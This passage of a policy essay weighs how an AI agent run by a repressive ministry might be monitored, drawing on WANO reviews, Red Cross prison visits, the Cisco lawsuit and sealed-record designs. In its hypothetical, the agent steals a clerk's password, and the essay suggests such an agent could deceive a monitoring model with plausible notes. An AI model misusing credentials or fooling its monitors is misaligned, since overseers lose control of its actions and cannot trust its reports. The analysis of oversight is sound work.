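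If the engineers confirm a theft, the developer will want to know how it happened. The ministry could try to reproduce the theft on a harmless task by asking the agent to prepare files on forty invented taxpayers and leaving the old document with the clerk's password where the agent would find it. It could then send the developer the complete log. The invented taxpayers would serve the same purpose as the cobalt in the Norwegian exercise. This would not work if the agent stole passwords only under the conditions of the original job, and it depends on the ministry wanting the fault repaired.

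A second model in the enclave, like the one that Gloria Z suggests, could sort the alarms without any person reading the text. Suppose it dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the real ones. About ten false alarms and four real faults would remain, so 29 per cent of the alarms would be real, up from less than half a per cent. This is the easiest way to get through a thousand alarms, and the report could stay as short as before. But the figures assume that the two models make different mistakes. If the same company trained both, they may make the same ones, and an agent able to deceive an official might also deceive a model by leaving a plausible explanation in its notes. People would still have to decide whether the remaining fourteen alarms are correct.

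The ministry and the developer would also have to agree on where the second model runs. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that rival states have jointly verified and that can run private computations for all of them. With this arrangement, the ministry would have to send the text that triggered its alarms to a building it only partly controls, and a wary official would probably refuse.

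A cleared inspector would give the most reliable answer. She could read the instruction, question the official who wrote it, and distinguish a stolen password from a late update to a list. She could not read a thousand alarms a week alone, but she could review the fourteen that the second model kept and a random sample of those it dismissed, to check whether it was discarding real faults.

The ministry could control her visit much as the hosts controlled the inspectors in 2009. The hosts collected phones and watches, issued numbered notepads and read every note before it left the secure area. Those precautions worked because the inspectors never saw the inside of the bomb. An inspector of AI alarms has to see the secret, and the ministry cannot take back what she remembers. It would therefore make her promise to keep silent, and she would leave with a reliable count of stolen passwords and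 forty names that she could not mention to anyone.

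## Nuclear plant reviews and Red Cross prison visits

Inspectors can be useful even if they promise to keep what they read confidential. Two international bodies have gained access on roughly those terms for decades, including in authoritarian states. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) sends engineers into nuclear power stations to look for safety problems, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sends delegates into prisons to look for abuse. WANO's reviewers resemble a monitor that looks only for stolen passwords, while the ICRC's delegates are closer to one that also reads the petition.

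### How nuclear operators review each other

Operators founded WANO in 1989 because the 1986 Chernobyl accident had convinced them that "an event at one plant impacted every plant", according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. Every organisation in the world that runs a nuclear power plant is now a member, according to the IAEA's *Operators*. That includes the operators in China, Russia and Iran. The IAEA also describes WANO as having no direct association with governments, though the operators in all three countries are state-owned.

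In a peer review, a team of experts from other members' plants visits a station and compares its work with what WANO calls standards of excellence. The team then writes a report for the operator on the station's strengths and what it should improve. WANO does not publish the report. WANO also gives the operator's chief executive a confidential numerical rating for each plant, which Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) describes as a measure of the plant's safety relative to the rest of the industry. WANO's head told EPRI Journal (2017) that he wanted chief executives to discuss their ratings with each other so that they would feel some peer pressure.

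WANO's reviews began in 1991 as a voluntary pilot and later became mandatory for members, according to Nuclear Engineering International. WANO has completed more than 1,000. It has also begun to collect about 60 indicators from each of more than 400 reactors every quarter. Most of these indicators are early warnings, such as a growing maintenance backlog, and WANO chose them by searching old review reports for signs that had preceded serious problems.

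WANO's indicators are the nearest thing in use to the quarterly anomaly report suggested for the ministry's AI agent. That report would count faults that had already happened, while the indicators are meant to show that a fault is becoming more likely. The ministry could add similar measures to its report, such as how many alerts its engineers had not yet sorted, how many unused passwords were still valid, and how long it took to install the developer's repairs. None of these figures would reveal much about the petition, although a sudden rise in unsorted alerts might show that the ministry had been busy.

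### What Fukushima changed, and what stayed secret

Because WANO keeps its reviews secret, when one finds a serious fault, the operator decides whether to tell the regulator or the people living near the plant. This concern became more pressing in March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but it gave the regulator that figure only four days before the disaster. WANO had no part in the calculation, but its reports go to the same sort of managers, who could withhold them in the same way.

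WANO set up a commission in April 2011. Among its five recommendations, listed by Felgate, in *Post Fukushima WANO*, were improvements to WANO's credibility and to its "visibility and transparency". The members approved them unanimously at a meeting in Shenzhen, China. Several changes followed:

- Reviews now take place every four years instead of every six, with a follow-up visit after two.
- WANO also reviews how decisions at an operator's headquarters affect safety at its plants.
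- It covers preparation for emergencies and severe accidents, which World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* describes as an addition to its earlier work on preventing accidents.
- It introduced the confidential rating.

These reforms increased operators' scrutiny of each other but did not make the reports public. World Nuclear News still describes WANO as working under strict confidentiality.

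The scope of the reviews may have mattered more at Fukushima than their secrecy. Reviewers who concentrate on how well the staff run a plant might not mention that the sea wall is too low, even in a published report. The six categories of fault proposed for the ministry's agent carry the same risk, because a monitor could report accurately on all six for years and miss a fault outside them that causes a disaster.

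Outsiders find it hard to judge how well WANO's reviews work. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) examined them for a European research project, but a confidentiality notice restricted the paper to the project's partners. The IAEA runs its own peer reviews of national regulators, and the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the agency did not systematically track whether countries carried out the recommendations. WANO's reviewers can check during follow-up visits whether plants have acted on their findings.

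WANO shows that authoritarian states will admit foreign experts, accept their criticism and hand over data every quarter. This is much weaker evidence that they would do so for an AI system used in repression. A power station has no secret purpose, so a reviewer can read the instruction behind an operator's mistake without learning anything politically dangerous. WANO covers commercial plants, not the reactors that make plutonium for weapons. A ministry that followed this example would let reviewers see the agent that handles tax refunds but not the one that handles petitions.

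Nuclear plant operators also have a stronger shared interest than interior ministries do. A meltdown in one country can lead another to shut its reactors, as when Germany decided to abandon nuclear power after Fukushima. If one ministry's AI agent steals a password, other ministries lose nothing unless their agents run on the same model. A Chinese nuclear engineer can usually inspect a French plant without anyone suspecting espionage, but a ministry would not welcome a review team from another country's security service.

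### What the Red Cross promises a jailer

The ICRC inspects prisons, the places a repressive government would most like to hide. Its delegates have visited prisoners since the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, according to *Visits to persons deprived of their freedom* (Aeschlimann and Roggo, 2007). In 2025 the ICRC made 1,437 visits to 557 places of detention, which held 678,337 people.

The ICRC negotiates its procedures with the authorities before visits begin. As the ICRC's *Respect for the life and dignity of the detainees* explains, delegates visit all the detainees in a prison and follow some of them individually afterwards. They also insist on talking to prisoners in private and on being able to return. They then write a report for the authority that runs the prison.

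The written policy on confidentiality, in the ICRC's *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross in the event* (2005), makes the promise of silence conditional. The ICRC keeps its findings private on the understanding that the authorities will take its recommendations into account. If they do not, it can take three further steps:

1. It can discreetly approach other governments, organisations or individuals who might have influence, and share confidential information with them if that is strictly necessary.
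2. It can state publicly that its talks with the government are going badly, without describing the abuse or what it recommended.
3. It can publicly condemn specific violations.

The ICRC publicly condemns violations only if four conditions all hold. The violations must be major, and repeated or likely to be repeated. Delegates must have seen them, or reliable and verifiable sources must have established them. Private efforts must have failed to stop them. Publicity must be in the interest of the people affected or threatened. Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, told the World Policy Conference in 2017 that it speaks out more because those responsible have shown no willingness to change than because of the atrocities themselves.

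Two details of the policy would be useful in designing an AI monitor. First, the government must also keep every part of the report secret. Under this rule, a ministry could not publish anomaly reports from good weeks and withhold those from bad ones, and a developer could not use a clean record in its advertising. Second, the ICRC treats a deliberate policy of abuse as a reason to consider going public, whereas safety telemetry leaves out whatever the operator intended.

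The ICRC also refuses to testify or hand over confidential documents in legal proceedings about specific violations. This protects its access, but it means a torturer may go free even though delegates recorded his victims' accounts.

### Silence at Abu Ghraib, in the CIA's prisons and in 1942

The ICRC's private reports rarely become public, but leaks have shown how the method worked in two American cases. In October 2003 delegates visited Abu Ghraib, a prison near Baghdad run by the US Army, and found men held naked in dark, empty cells. They broke off the visit and asked for an explanation. A military intelligence officer told them it was "part of the process". The ICRC complained privately, and in February 2004 it gave the occupying authorities a full report on its findings in Iraq. The Wall Street Journal published the report in May, after American television had shown soldiers' photographs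 of the abuse.

Many of those photographs date from the weeks after the October visit, so the ICRC's complaint did not stop the abuse straight away. The army's criminal inquiry began in January 2004, when a soldier handed in a disc of the pictures. But the delegates had found the abuse months before the public did, and had told people with the power to end it. Of the four tests set out earlier, the visits met those for detection and secrecy, but nobody acted quickly enough on what the delegates found.

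The ICRC could not visit the CIA's prisoners while the abuse was happening. The agency held suspected terrorists in secret prisons from 2002, and ICRC delegates first met fourteen of them in late 2006, after the United States had moved them to Guantánamo Bay. In a confidential report of February 2007, which The New York Review of Books published in 2009, the ICRC concluded that their treatment had amounted to torture. While the CIA was holding these men in secret, the United States let the ICRC visit hundreds of other prisoners at Guantánamo. A government can thus accept a monitor that looks for abuse and still commit the worst abuse in places the monitor never sees, which is also the problem with the ministry's hidden machines.

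In October 1942, during the Second World War, the ICRC's governing committee considered a public appeal about the treatment of civilians. By then it had information about the deportation and killing of Jews, although the draft did not name them. The committee decided to publish nothing. Some members feared for the ICRC's work with prisoners of war, and the Swiss government did not want to provoke Germany. The ICRC has since called its failure to help the victims of Nazi persecution the greatest in its history.

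Nobody can know whether an appeal would have saved lives. But the committee was protecting its access to one group by keeping quiet about the murder of another, and the present policy seems to allow less room for that. The policy's last condition concerns the interest of the people affected or threatened by the violation, not of everyone the ICRC helps. Under the policy, the ICRC also has a greater responsibility when it witnesses very serious events that the public doesn't know about. Even so, delegates have to consider both long-term and immediate interests, which leaves them plenty of discretion.

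A developer could face a smaller version of the same choice. Suppose its engineers learn about the petition while repairing agents that the same government uses in hospitals. If the developer speaks out, the government may end the whole contract, and patients could suffer. With a published policy like the ICRC's, the developer would at least have to decide in advance when it would speak out, and the ministry would know this before signing the contract.

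### Whether visits reduce abuse

The ICRC's medical coordinator for detention told Swissinfo that it was not clear that its prison visits had "a tangible effect on the incidence of torture", though they did help the people visited. The ICRC regards private access to detainees as essential, even if it lends a guilty government some respectability.

The largest study of the subject is Richard Carver and Lisa Handley's book *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), which covers 16 countries from 1985 to 2014. Its researchers scored each country's laws and practices on detention, prosecution, complaints and monitoring, and compared them with a score for how common, widespread and severe torture was. *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* (Petersen 2018), a critique by a former vice-chair of the UN's torture prevention subcommittee, summarises the results. Places with better monitoring in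 practice tended to have less torture. But once the researchers allowed for democracy, conflict, wealth and population, only good detention practice had a nearly consistent link with less torture. Such practice includes telling a prisoner's family where he is, giving him access to a lawyer and holding nobody in secret.

This doesn't mean that monitoring fails. Monitors may be the reason that a police station begins to call families and lawyers, but the statistics would attribute the benefit to detention practice. Petersen argues that the measures reinforce each other and that ranking them separately can mislead. He also points out that the study pooled good and bad monitoring and did not analyse whether governments carried out the monitors' recommendations.

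The study is also weak evidence about the ICRC's own method. The feature of monitoring most strongly associated with less torture was that nobody punished the monitors for their work. Publishing reports was also associated with less torture, but the ICRC reports to governments privately. Publication may discourage torture, or it may be easier in countries that torture less.

Abuse is hard to count, and better monitoring can raise the count even when abuse has not increased. A country with a free press and active inspectors may record more torture than a country where victims are afraid to speak. Carver and Handley found that, by one existing scale, torture was much more common in the United Kingdom than in Ethiopia. The same could happen with AI agents. The first ministry to install a good monitor would report the most passwords stolen by its agent, and a careless reader might conclude that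 its agent was the worst.

Comparing prisons that the ICRC visits with prisons it does not visit would not show whether visits reduce abuse either, because governments choose whether to admit the ICRC. If less abusive governments admit it more often, visits will seem to help even if they have no effect.

Petersen warns most strongly that poor-quality prevention may give legitimacy to places that torture. By the end of the study period, countries met international standards on monitoring far better than those on prosecuting torturers. One explanation is that governments find it easier to let an inspector in than to put a police officer on trial. A ministry might accept an AI monitor for the same reason.

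### Which governments keep the Red Cross out

*Success Factors for Humanitarian Access* (2022), a statistical study of the ICRC's annual reports, found that all but 9 of 143 governments had granted access to detainees in at least one year examined. On its face, this strongly supports the idea that states will accept a monitor that sees abuse, provided it keeps quiet.

The count is generous, though, because visiting a single detainee in a year counted as access. In some cases the data could not distinguish full access from partial access. The study also sorted governments by how well they protected people from killing and torture by the state. Outside armed conflict, more abusive governments were less likely to admit the ICRC. The study attributes this to fear of exposure despite the promise of confidentiality, and cites the leak of findings about Guantánamo as a possible reason for that fear.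 During armed conflicts, abusive governments were not clearly less likely to grant access.

Countries with smaller economies and countries at war admitted the ICRC more often, and governments that had refused were more likely to change their minds when the ICRC delivered more aid to civilians. High-level meetings had at most a weak effect. *Legitimacy and Compliance with International Law* (2013), which covers civil wars from 1991 to 2006, likewise found that governments dependent on foreign aid granted access more often, as did democracies. The two studies suggest that a repressive country at peace, with a large economy and no need of foreign aid, has the least reason to open its prisons. Such a country is also the most likely to run a large AI system for watching its citizens, and it would need little that a monitor's sponsor could offer, except perhaps a better model.

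Some refusals have lasted for years. In 1998 Tajikistan turned the ICRC away, saying its law barred detainees under investigation from outside contact, and the ICRC's report for 2009 still mentions suspended negotiations there. Syria let delegates into Damascus central prison in September 2011, but throughout the war that followed, the ICRC kept asking for access to all the country's places of detention. When the government fell in December 2024, rebels opened Sednaya, a military prison where the government had tortured and killed thousands of people. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, later said that the images from Sednaya and other Syrian prisons showed the suffering that ICRC visits can prevent. A study that treated one visited detainee as access would have counted Syria as allowing access.

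### Borrowing the method for an AI monitor

Confidentiality therefore buys some access without requiring the monitor to ignore repression, though least where repression is worst. An AI monitor on the ICRC's model would look for files on petitioners as well as for stolen passwords, and an outside body would raise the files privately with the minister. Such an arrangement would differ from both existing bodies in ways that affect whether a ministry would agree to it:

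| | WANO | ICRC | Sealed AI monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Technical safety problems | Ill-treatment of detainees | Faults in the agent, and repression if the ministry agrees |
| How often | Review every four years, data every quarter | In 2025, an average of 2.6 visits to each place | Every action |
| Who gets the findings | The plant's operator | The detaining authority | The developer |
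| Basis for access | Membership | Treaty right in wars between states, otherwise consent | A contract |

Most of the ICRC's authority comes from the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect victims of war, while no treaty gives anyone a right to inspect a ministry's AI agent. This difference, shown in the last row, matters less than it seems to, because the Conventions give the ICRC no right to visit people whom a government arrests in peacetime. For those visits, it relies on the statutes of the Red Cross movement, which governments helped to adopt, and on persuading each government separately. An AI monitor would need the same consent, but it would start without the ICRC's 160-year reputation for keeping its word.

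A private company is a poor substitute for the ICRC as the recipient. The ministry pays the developer, which gives the developer a reason to overlook the petition. The developer's competitors or home government may also want to see the findings. A court could order the developer to hand them over, whereas international courts have accepted the ICRC's refusal to testify. In 2022, Israel's ministries worried about lawsuits against foreign cloud companies, and an authoritarian ministry would probably worry more. It would make sense to send the developer only the reports of stolen passwords and let a separate body, with no contract to protect, see the files on petitioners. The ICRC might not want the job, because it could lose access to prisons over a software dispute.

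Continuous data would change the agreement between monitor and government more than anything else. A host can prepare for a visit, as the SS did in June 1944 when it cleaned and decorated the Theresienstadt ghetto, from which it was sending Jews to Auschwitz. The ICRC delegate who toured the ghetto wrote a favourable report. A monitor that checks every action is harder to fool in this way, and a ministry would fear it for that reason.

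The body could settle for visits instead. Suppose an inspector comes once a month and reads 100 sessions, chosen at random from the 12,000 that the ministry's agent handled. Her chance of seeing at least one session of a given kind depends on how many there are:

- If 400 sessions concern petitions, one session in 30 does, and the chance that she misses them all is (29/30)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 per cent.
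- If the ministry compiles files on just forty signatories, in forty sessions, she will miss them all about 72 per cent of the time.
- If the agent steals a password in three sessions, she will miss all three about 98 per cent of the time.

Occasional visits are good for finding a large campaign of repression but not a rare fault in the agent. Automatic checks of passwords are good at finding such faults but bad at finding repression, so a government could accept both methods and still reveal far less than a complete log would. The inspector's sample would still have to come from all the ministry's machines, and the ministry would have to keep a month of sessions for her to choose from.

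An inspector who only reads sessions also doesn't hear from the people whom the ICRC considers most important. ICRC delegates learn about torture largely by talking to prisoners in private. The inspector would see only what officials typed and what the agent did. The forty petitioners would not know that she existed, so they could not tell her that the police had come to their homes, or that one of them had lost her job.

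She could still copy the ICRC's practice of following individuals. The ministry would have to let her take the petitioners' names out of the building, but she could then return a year later and ask the minister what had happened to each of them. He might hesitate to arrest someone she was going to ask about, even if she had promised never to publish his answer.

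## The Cisco lawsuit and the complicity of suppliers

The inspector keeps the ministry's secrets for the sake of the people in its files, but a developer that promises the same secrecy is promising it to a paying customer. This raises the question of *complicity*, or responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. American courts considered a similar question for fifteen years in a lawsuit against Cisco, a maker of networking equipment. Followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China banned in 1999, accused Cisco of building surveillance technology for their persecution. The Supreme Court ruled against them in June 2026, but no court decided whether the accusations were true.

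### A surveillance system made to order

The plaintiffs are thirteen Chinese nationals and one American citizen. Their allegations appear in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (Berzon and Christen, 2023), an appeals court ruling in the case. They concern the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system that the Communist Party and the police wanted for finding Falun Gong believers online. China lacked the technology to build it. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, allegedly began meeting President Jiang Zemin in 1998 to discuss the project, and in 2001 the police chose Cisco to submit a high-level design. According to the complaint, Cisco then supplied:

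- a library of "signatures", patterns of internet activity that singled out Falun Gong users;
- databases that police anywhere in China could search, with a "lifetime" profile of each believer that included past interrogations;
- a tool for spotting the pictures that believers forwarded by email;
- regular updates with new signatures, and training for the police and for Office 610, the party body set up to suppress Falun Gong.

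All the plaintiffs say the system led the police to them or their relatives. Nearly all say officials used information from it while torturing them to make them renounce their beliefs. One relative died from a beating in detention.

The plaintiffs also say Cisco knew what the system was for. The party called its campaign a *douzheng*, which the plaintiffs translate as "violent struggle", and a Cisco presentation allegedly listed this among the project's key purposes. A training session described believers as "viruses". In seven years between 2002 and 2010, shareholders proposed resolutions about human rights abuses, and consultants hired by Cisco sent it news reports describing torture.

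Cisco called the allegations unfounded and offensive, according to AsiaOne's *US Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong*. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief on Cisco's side, maintains that the company lawfully sold China networking hardware and software. The case never reached trial, and at that early stage the judges had to assume the plaintiffs' account was true.

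### Fifteen years in the courts

The lawsuit relied mainly on two laws. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 allows federal courts to hear claims by foreigners over violations of international law. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 lets a victim sue any individual who "subjects" him to torture.

A district judge dismissed the case in 2014 because the claims had too little connection with the United States and the complaint did not adequately show that Cisco had aided and abetted the abuses (Wang, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Narrows Human Rights Litigation Options*). In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived the claims against Cisco because its staff in California had allegedly done much of the work. It also revived one plaintiff's torture claim against Chambers and another executive. Judge Morgan Christen agreed about the torture claim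 but would have dismissed the others, because holding Cisco liable would require an American court to find that China's government had broken international law.

Cisco appealed to the Supreme Court with the Trump administration's support. In January 2026, the justices agreed to consider two of Cisco's three questions, according to the official docket, *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Doe I, et al* (US Supreme Court, 2025). They took up whether either law covers people who help others commit abuses. The third question concerned the helper's state of mind, judging by the plaintiffs' version in *Brief in Opposition* (Hoffman, Sweetser and colleagues, 2025).

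On 23 June, in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), six justices of the US Supreme Court held that courts may not create new rights to sue under the 1789 law. They left in place only suits over three offences that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors. Since the law allowed no suit over the persecution itself, it allowed none against Cisco for assisting it. Eight justices also held that the 1991 law does not cover those who aid and abet torture. The formal judgment, *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe I, et al* (US Supreme Court, 2026), reversed the Ninth Circuit, returned the case to it and ordered the plaintiffs to pay Cisco $3,685.64 in costs. The opinion requires the dismissal of the claims against Cisco under the 1789 law, so the Ninth Circuit has little left to decide.

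The ruling does not clear Cisco of the allegations. The majority objected that Congress, not judges, should decide who can sue. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that Cisco had not disputed before the Court that international law prohibits aiding and abetting such abuses.

Other companies can still benefit from the ruling. Three weeks after it was issued, CACI (2026), a contractor that had supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib, cited it in its own appeal. David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, backed the plaintiffs. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech to Aid Repression Abroad*, he argues that the ruling prevents any effective examination of the claims under federal law. But the risk to suppliers was already small. Sotomayor cited a study that found only about 300 lawsuits under the 1789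 law by 2022, 52 of them successful.

### Assistance, knowledge and purpose

The Ninth Circuit's ruling no longer helps the plaintiffs, but it contains a careful survey of how international tribunals have judged people who helped others commit crimes. Even Christen called this part of Judge Marsha Berzon's opinion cogent. Someone is guilty of aiding and abetting if his assistance had a substantial effect on the crime and he had the required state of mind.

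Courts have held people responsible for several kinds of assistance. After the Second World War, a British tribunal convicted the owner of a chemical company for selling poison gas to the SS. The gas was a delousing agent that he could lawfully have sold to anyone else. An American tribunal held Waldemar Klingelhoefer responsible as an accessory to murder because he had found and evaluated lists of Communist officials and given the lists to the unit that killed those officials. More recently, the tribunal for Sierra Leone upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia, partly because he had supplied rebels with satellite phones and other communications equipment.

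Cisco argued that its products also had lawful uses. Berzon replied that assistance is judged by its effect in the actual case, so the supplier of a harmless product can still be an accomplice. She also rejected Cisco's claim that a supplier must specifically direct its help towards a crime, because later judgments had repudiated the judgment Cisco relied on. The alleged assistance was more significant because China could not have built the system itself at the time.

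An AI agent that finds and evaluates dissidents for a ministry does similar work to Klingelhoefer's, and its supplier could well be giving substantial assistance if the ministry then tortures the dissidents. A check for stolen passwords contributes much less. But tribunals consider all of a defendant's contributions together, so a developer that supplied both the agent and the check could not ask a court to consider only the check.

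American appeals courts disagree about what state of mind makes a supplier liable for assisting a crime. Under the Ninth Circuit's knowledge standard, a supplier is liable if it was aware of a substantial likelihood that its acts would assist a crime, even if it did not know exactly which one. Two other federal appeals courts require the supplier to have acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime, a standard they borrowed from the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The Ninth Circuit's ruling deepened this split, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Allows Human Rights Claims Against Cisco to Proceed*.

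Berzon thought the allegations against Cisco probably also met the purpose standard, though it sounds much harder to meet. If the plaintiffs were right, Cisco had tailored its software and training to the persecution and would not have won the contracts otherwise.

Hiding the petition from the developer would do little to protect the developer under the knowledge standard. Berzon held that a court can infer knowledge from widespread public reporting, and she listed State Department reports on the persecution of Falun Gong dating back to 1999. A developer that sells to a notorious interior ministry does not need to see forty names to know what its agent may be doing. Under the purpose standard, ignorance of the petition would help the developer more, but a promise to keep such operations secret would count against it.

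### Wilful blindness

The American legal doctrine of *wilful blindness* treats a person who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if he had known it. Making sure that it never finds out how a government uses its product may therefore not protect a supplier from liability.

The Supreme Court gave the modern test in a 2011 patent dispute about deep fryers, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*. A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's fryer, using one sold outside the United States, which carried no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied anything. The Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if two things are true:

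1. He believes there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. He takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Carelessness is not enough, and neither is knowingly running a risk.

A developer that sells to the interior ministry could easily meet the first condition, because it can read about the ministry in the newspapers. The second depends on why the monitor ignores the petition. If the developer sells the same simple password check to hospitals, banks and ministries, it has an ordinary reason for leaving out the customer's instructions. If its engineers had built a check for files on dissidents and a manager told them to remove it for this customer, the omission would look much more like the manufacturer's silence towards its lawyer. The evidence for either explanation would probably come from internal emails.

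The doctrine can satisfy the knowledge requirement, but the prosecution or plaintiff still has to show that the developer assisted the crime. It also comes from American domestic law, so an international tribunal would not have to apply it. It matters only where the developer lacks actual knowledge, and a warning from a journalist or a petitioner's family might provide that, whatever the monitor leaves out. Microsoft did not read Unit 8200's files, but it withdrew services once it had evidence from elsewhere.

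### Responsibility outside the courtroom

A company can bear responsibility for harm even when no court can hear a case against it. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are not legally binding, but many companies say they follow them. They distinguish three ways in which a company can be involved in harm:

| Involvement | Example in the ministry's case | What the company should do |
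|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | The developer's own staff publish the petitioners' tax returns | Stop, and help to repair the damage |
| It contributes to the harm | The developer adapts the agent to find dissidents | Stop contributing, press the ministry to stop, and help to repair the damage |
| Its product is directly linked to the harm | The ministry uses an ordinary office agent on the petition, in breach of its contract | Press the ministry to stop, and consider ending the contract |

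A company can move from the third row to the second. John Ruggie, who drafted the principles, described a continuum between the two, and a developer that keeps supplying the ministry after learning about the petition would be moving along it. Under the principles, companies should also investigate harm they might be involved in. A monitor that ignores the petition makes this harder, and a developer that has arranged not to see a harm can hardly press a minister to stop it.

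Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Lepora is a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and Goodin is a political philosopher. They argue that an accomplice's blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much she contributed to it, how responsible she was for contributing, and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Her responsibility depends partly on what she knew or should have known. She can be complicit without wanting the wrong to happen, though wanting it makes her more blameworthy.

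The words "should have known" mean that deliberate ignorance is no excuse. But Lepora and Goodin also accept that complicity can be justified. A doctor who treats a torture victim may be helping the torturers, who want the victim fit for another session, but treating him may still be right. A developer could therefore admit that its monitor makes it somewhat complicit and argue that the monitor does enough good to outweigh this. The developer would then have to show who benefits from the monitor.

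### Four ways to build the monitor

The developer's position depends on what the monitor does with the official's instruction to compile forty files. Four designs are possible:

| Design | What the developer knows | What evidence survives | Would a repressive government accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never records the purpose | Who the customer is, and how often the agent misused passwords | Fault reports, contracts and emails | The most likely of the four |
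| Sees the purpose and deletes it | The same, and that its software reads the instructions | The same, with proof of which program ran | Possibly, if it trusts the chip and the deletion |
| Seals a record that a court could open | The same, and that a record exists which it cannot read | The instruction, the names and the official's identity, if the record and its key survive | Unlikely, except under strong pressure |
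| Reports grave abuse to a third party | That the monitor looks for abuse, and more if the third party tells it | The third party's reports and anything attached to them | The least likely |

The developer learns almost the same amount from the monitor in the first two designs, but the designs differ morally. In the first, the monitor sits where the agent logs in, and the petition never reaches it. In the second, the developer has written software that reads an order to compile files on dissidents and then destroys its copy. Deleting text is good practice when it protects the people the text describes, but here it mainly protects the official, because the ministry still has the forty names. Courts can also penalise a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, so a credible complaint from a petitioner might oblige the developer to try to stop the deletion.

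The second design catches more faults because it can compare the agent's actions with its orders. The developer would have to decide whether catching those extra faults is worth destroying evidence of repression.

The fourth design requires deciding what counts as grave. A monitor might report an order to prepare a list of people to arrest or torture, but officials rarely need to type one into an AI agent. The forty files might look like routine paperwork. The Cisco plaintiffs' complaint also begins with databases and internet records and gets to torture later. A government might object less if the third party kept reports confidential, as the Red Cross does, but the monitor would still be reporting on it to an outsider.

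Even the first design leaves more evidence than the ministry might expect. The Cisco plaintiffs had brochures, presentations and references to the company's internal files, which did much to persuade the Ninth Circuit that Cisco plausibly knew about the abuses. A developer's sales pitch to the interior ministry could be equally damaging. The plaintiffs also needed to link the technology to their own arrests. The forty petitioners could not show that link if they never learned that an AI agent had compiled their files.

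### A record that only a court can open

A sealed record could provide the missing link without revealing anything for years. The monitor would encrypt the official's instruction and the resulting files. Several bodies would each hold a share of the key, and a fixed number of them would have to combine their shares to read the record.

The standard method, called secret sharing, uses simple geometry. Suppose the key is the number 7. The enclave picks a random line that passes through 7 at the point where *x* = 0, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each of three bodies one point on it:

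- The first receives (1, 10).
- The second receives (2, 13).
- The third receives (3, 16).

Any two of the bodies can draw the line and find the key, which is the value of *y* at *x* = 0. From the first two points, *y* rises by 3 when *x* rises by 1, so the key is 10 − 3 = 7. One body alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through its single point could cross *x* = 0 at any height. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit. To require three shares out of five, the enclave would use a parabola instead of a line.

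Choosing the five holders would be harder than the mathematics. The ministry would want friendly governments, and the petitioners would want human rights groups. A foreign intelligence service that bribed or hacked three holders could read everything, and nobody could read the record if three holders lost their shares or refused to cooperate. The holders would also need an agreed rule for opening it, such as a request from a named court, and the ministry would have to accept that rule years before knowing who would be asking.

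The encrypted files also have to be stored somewhere. If they were kept in the ministry's own building, officials could burn the disks when the government was about to fall. A log held elsewhere would prove that the files had existed but could not restore them. Copies in a neutral country would survive, but a spy agency could steal them and wait for a chance to obtain the shares.

A sealed record could also endanger the petitioners, because it would contain their names and tax returns, and a later government might treat them no better than the present one does. The monitor could seal the record with two keys, one for the orders and the officials who gave them, and another for the petitioners' names. A court could then establish who ran the operation before anyone decided whether to identify its targets.

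After the Cisco ruling, the petitioners could not use such evidence to sue the developer in an American court for aiding and abetting under the 1789 law. They would have to rely on another country's courts, an international tribunal or a future government in their own country. Many records might never be opened. But an official who knew that a court might one day read his order could hesitate to give it, or he could use an unmonitored AI system instead.

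The developer has its own reason to dislike a sealed record, which might also show how useful its agent had been to the ministry. Both would be safer if nobody kept a record, so there is some reason to doubt a developer who says that only the customer objected to one.

### The case that the developer is complicit

The argument for complicity begins with the fact that a developer chooses what not to monitor. Software that can compile files on dissidents can probably also recognise such files. A developer that reports stolen passwords but ignores the files has decided that only the passwords matter. It cannot claim that it was technically unable to look, and the "should have known" standard applies to it more clearly than to a supplier of ordinary office software.

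The ministry is also buying secrecy. If it would refuse a monitor that might expose the petition, the sale depends on the promise to hide the petition. The plaintiffs similarly accuse Cisco of winning contracts by adapting its offer to what the party wanted. Hiding a wrong is usually less blameworthy than committing it, but many legal systems treat a promise of concealment made beforehand as a form of help, because it makes the wrongdoer more willing to act. An official who knows that no record will leave the building has less to fear when he orders the files.

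The monitor also makes the agent more useful for repression. Suppose the tax office's security system locks the agent out one night in ten because the agent has used somebody else's password. Correcting this behavior gives the ministry about three more nights of work a month. It also removes a source of leaks, since an agent that breaks into other departments leaves traces that a disgruntled clerk might find. The complaint against Cisco covers maintenance, testing and upgrades as well as the original equipment. A developer that receives fault reports and sends back a better model every few months provides much the same service.

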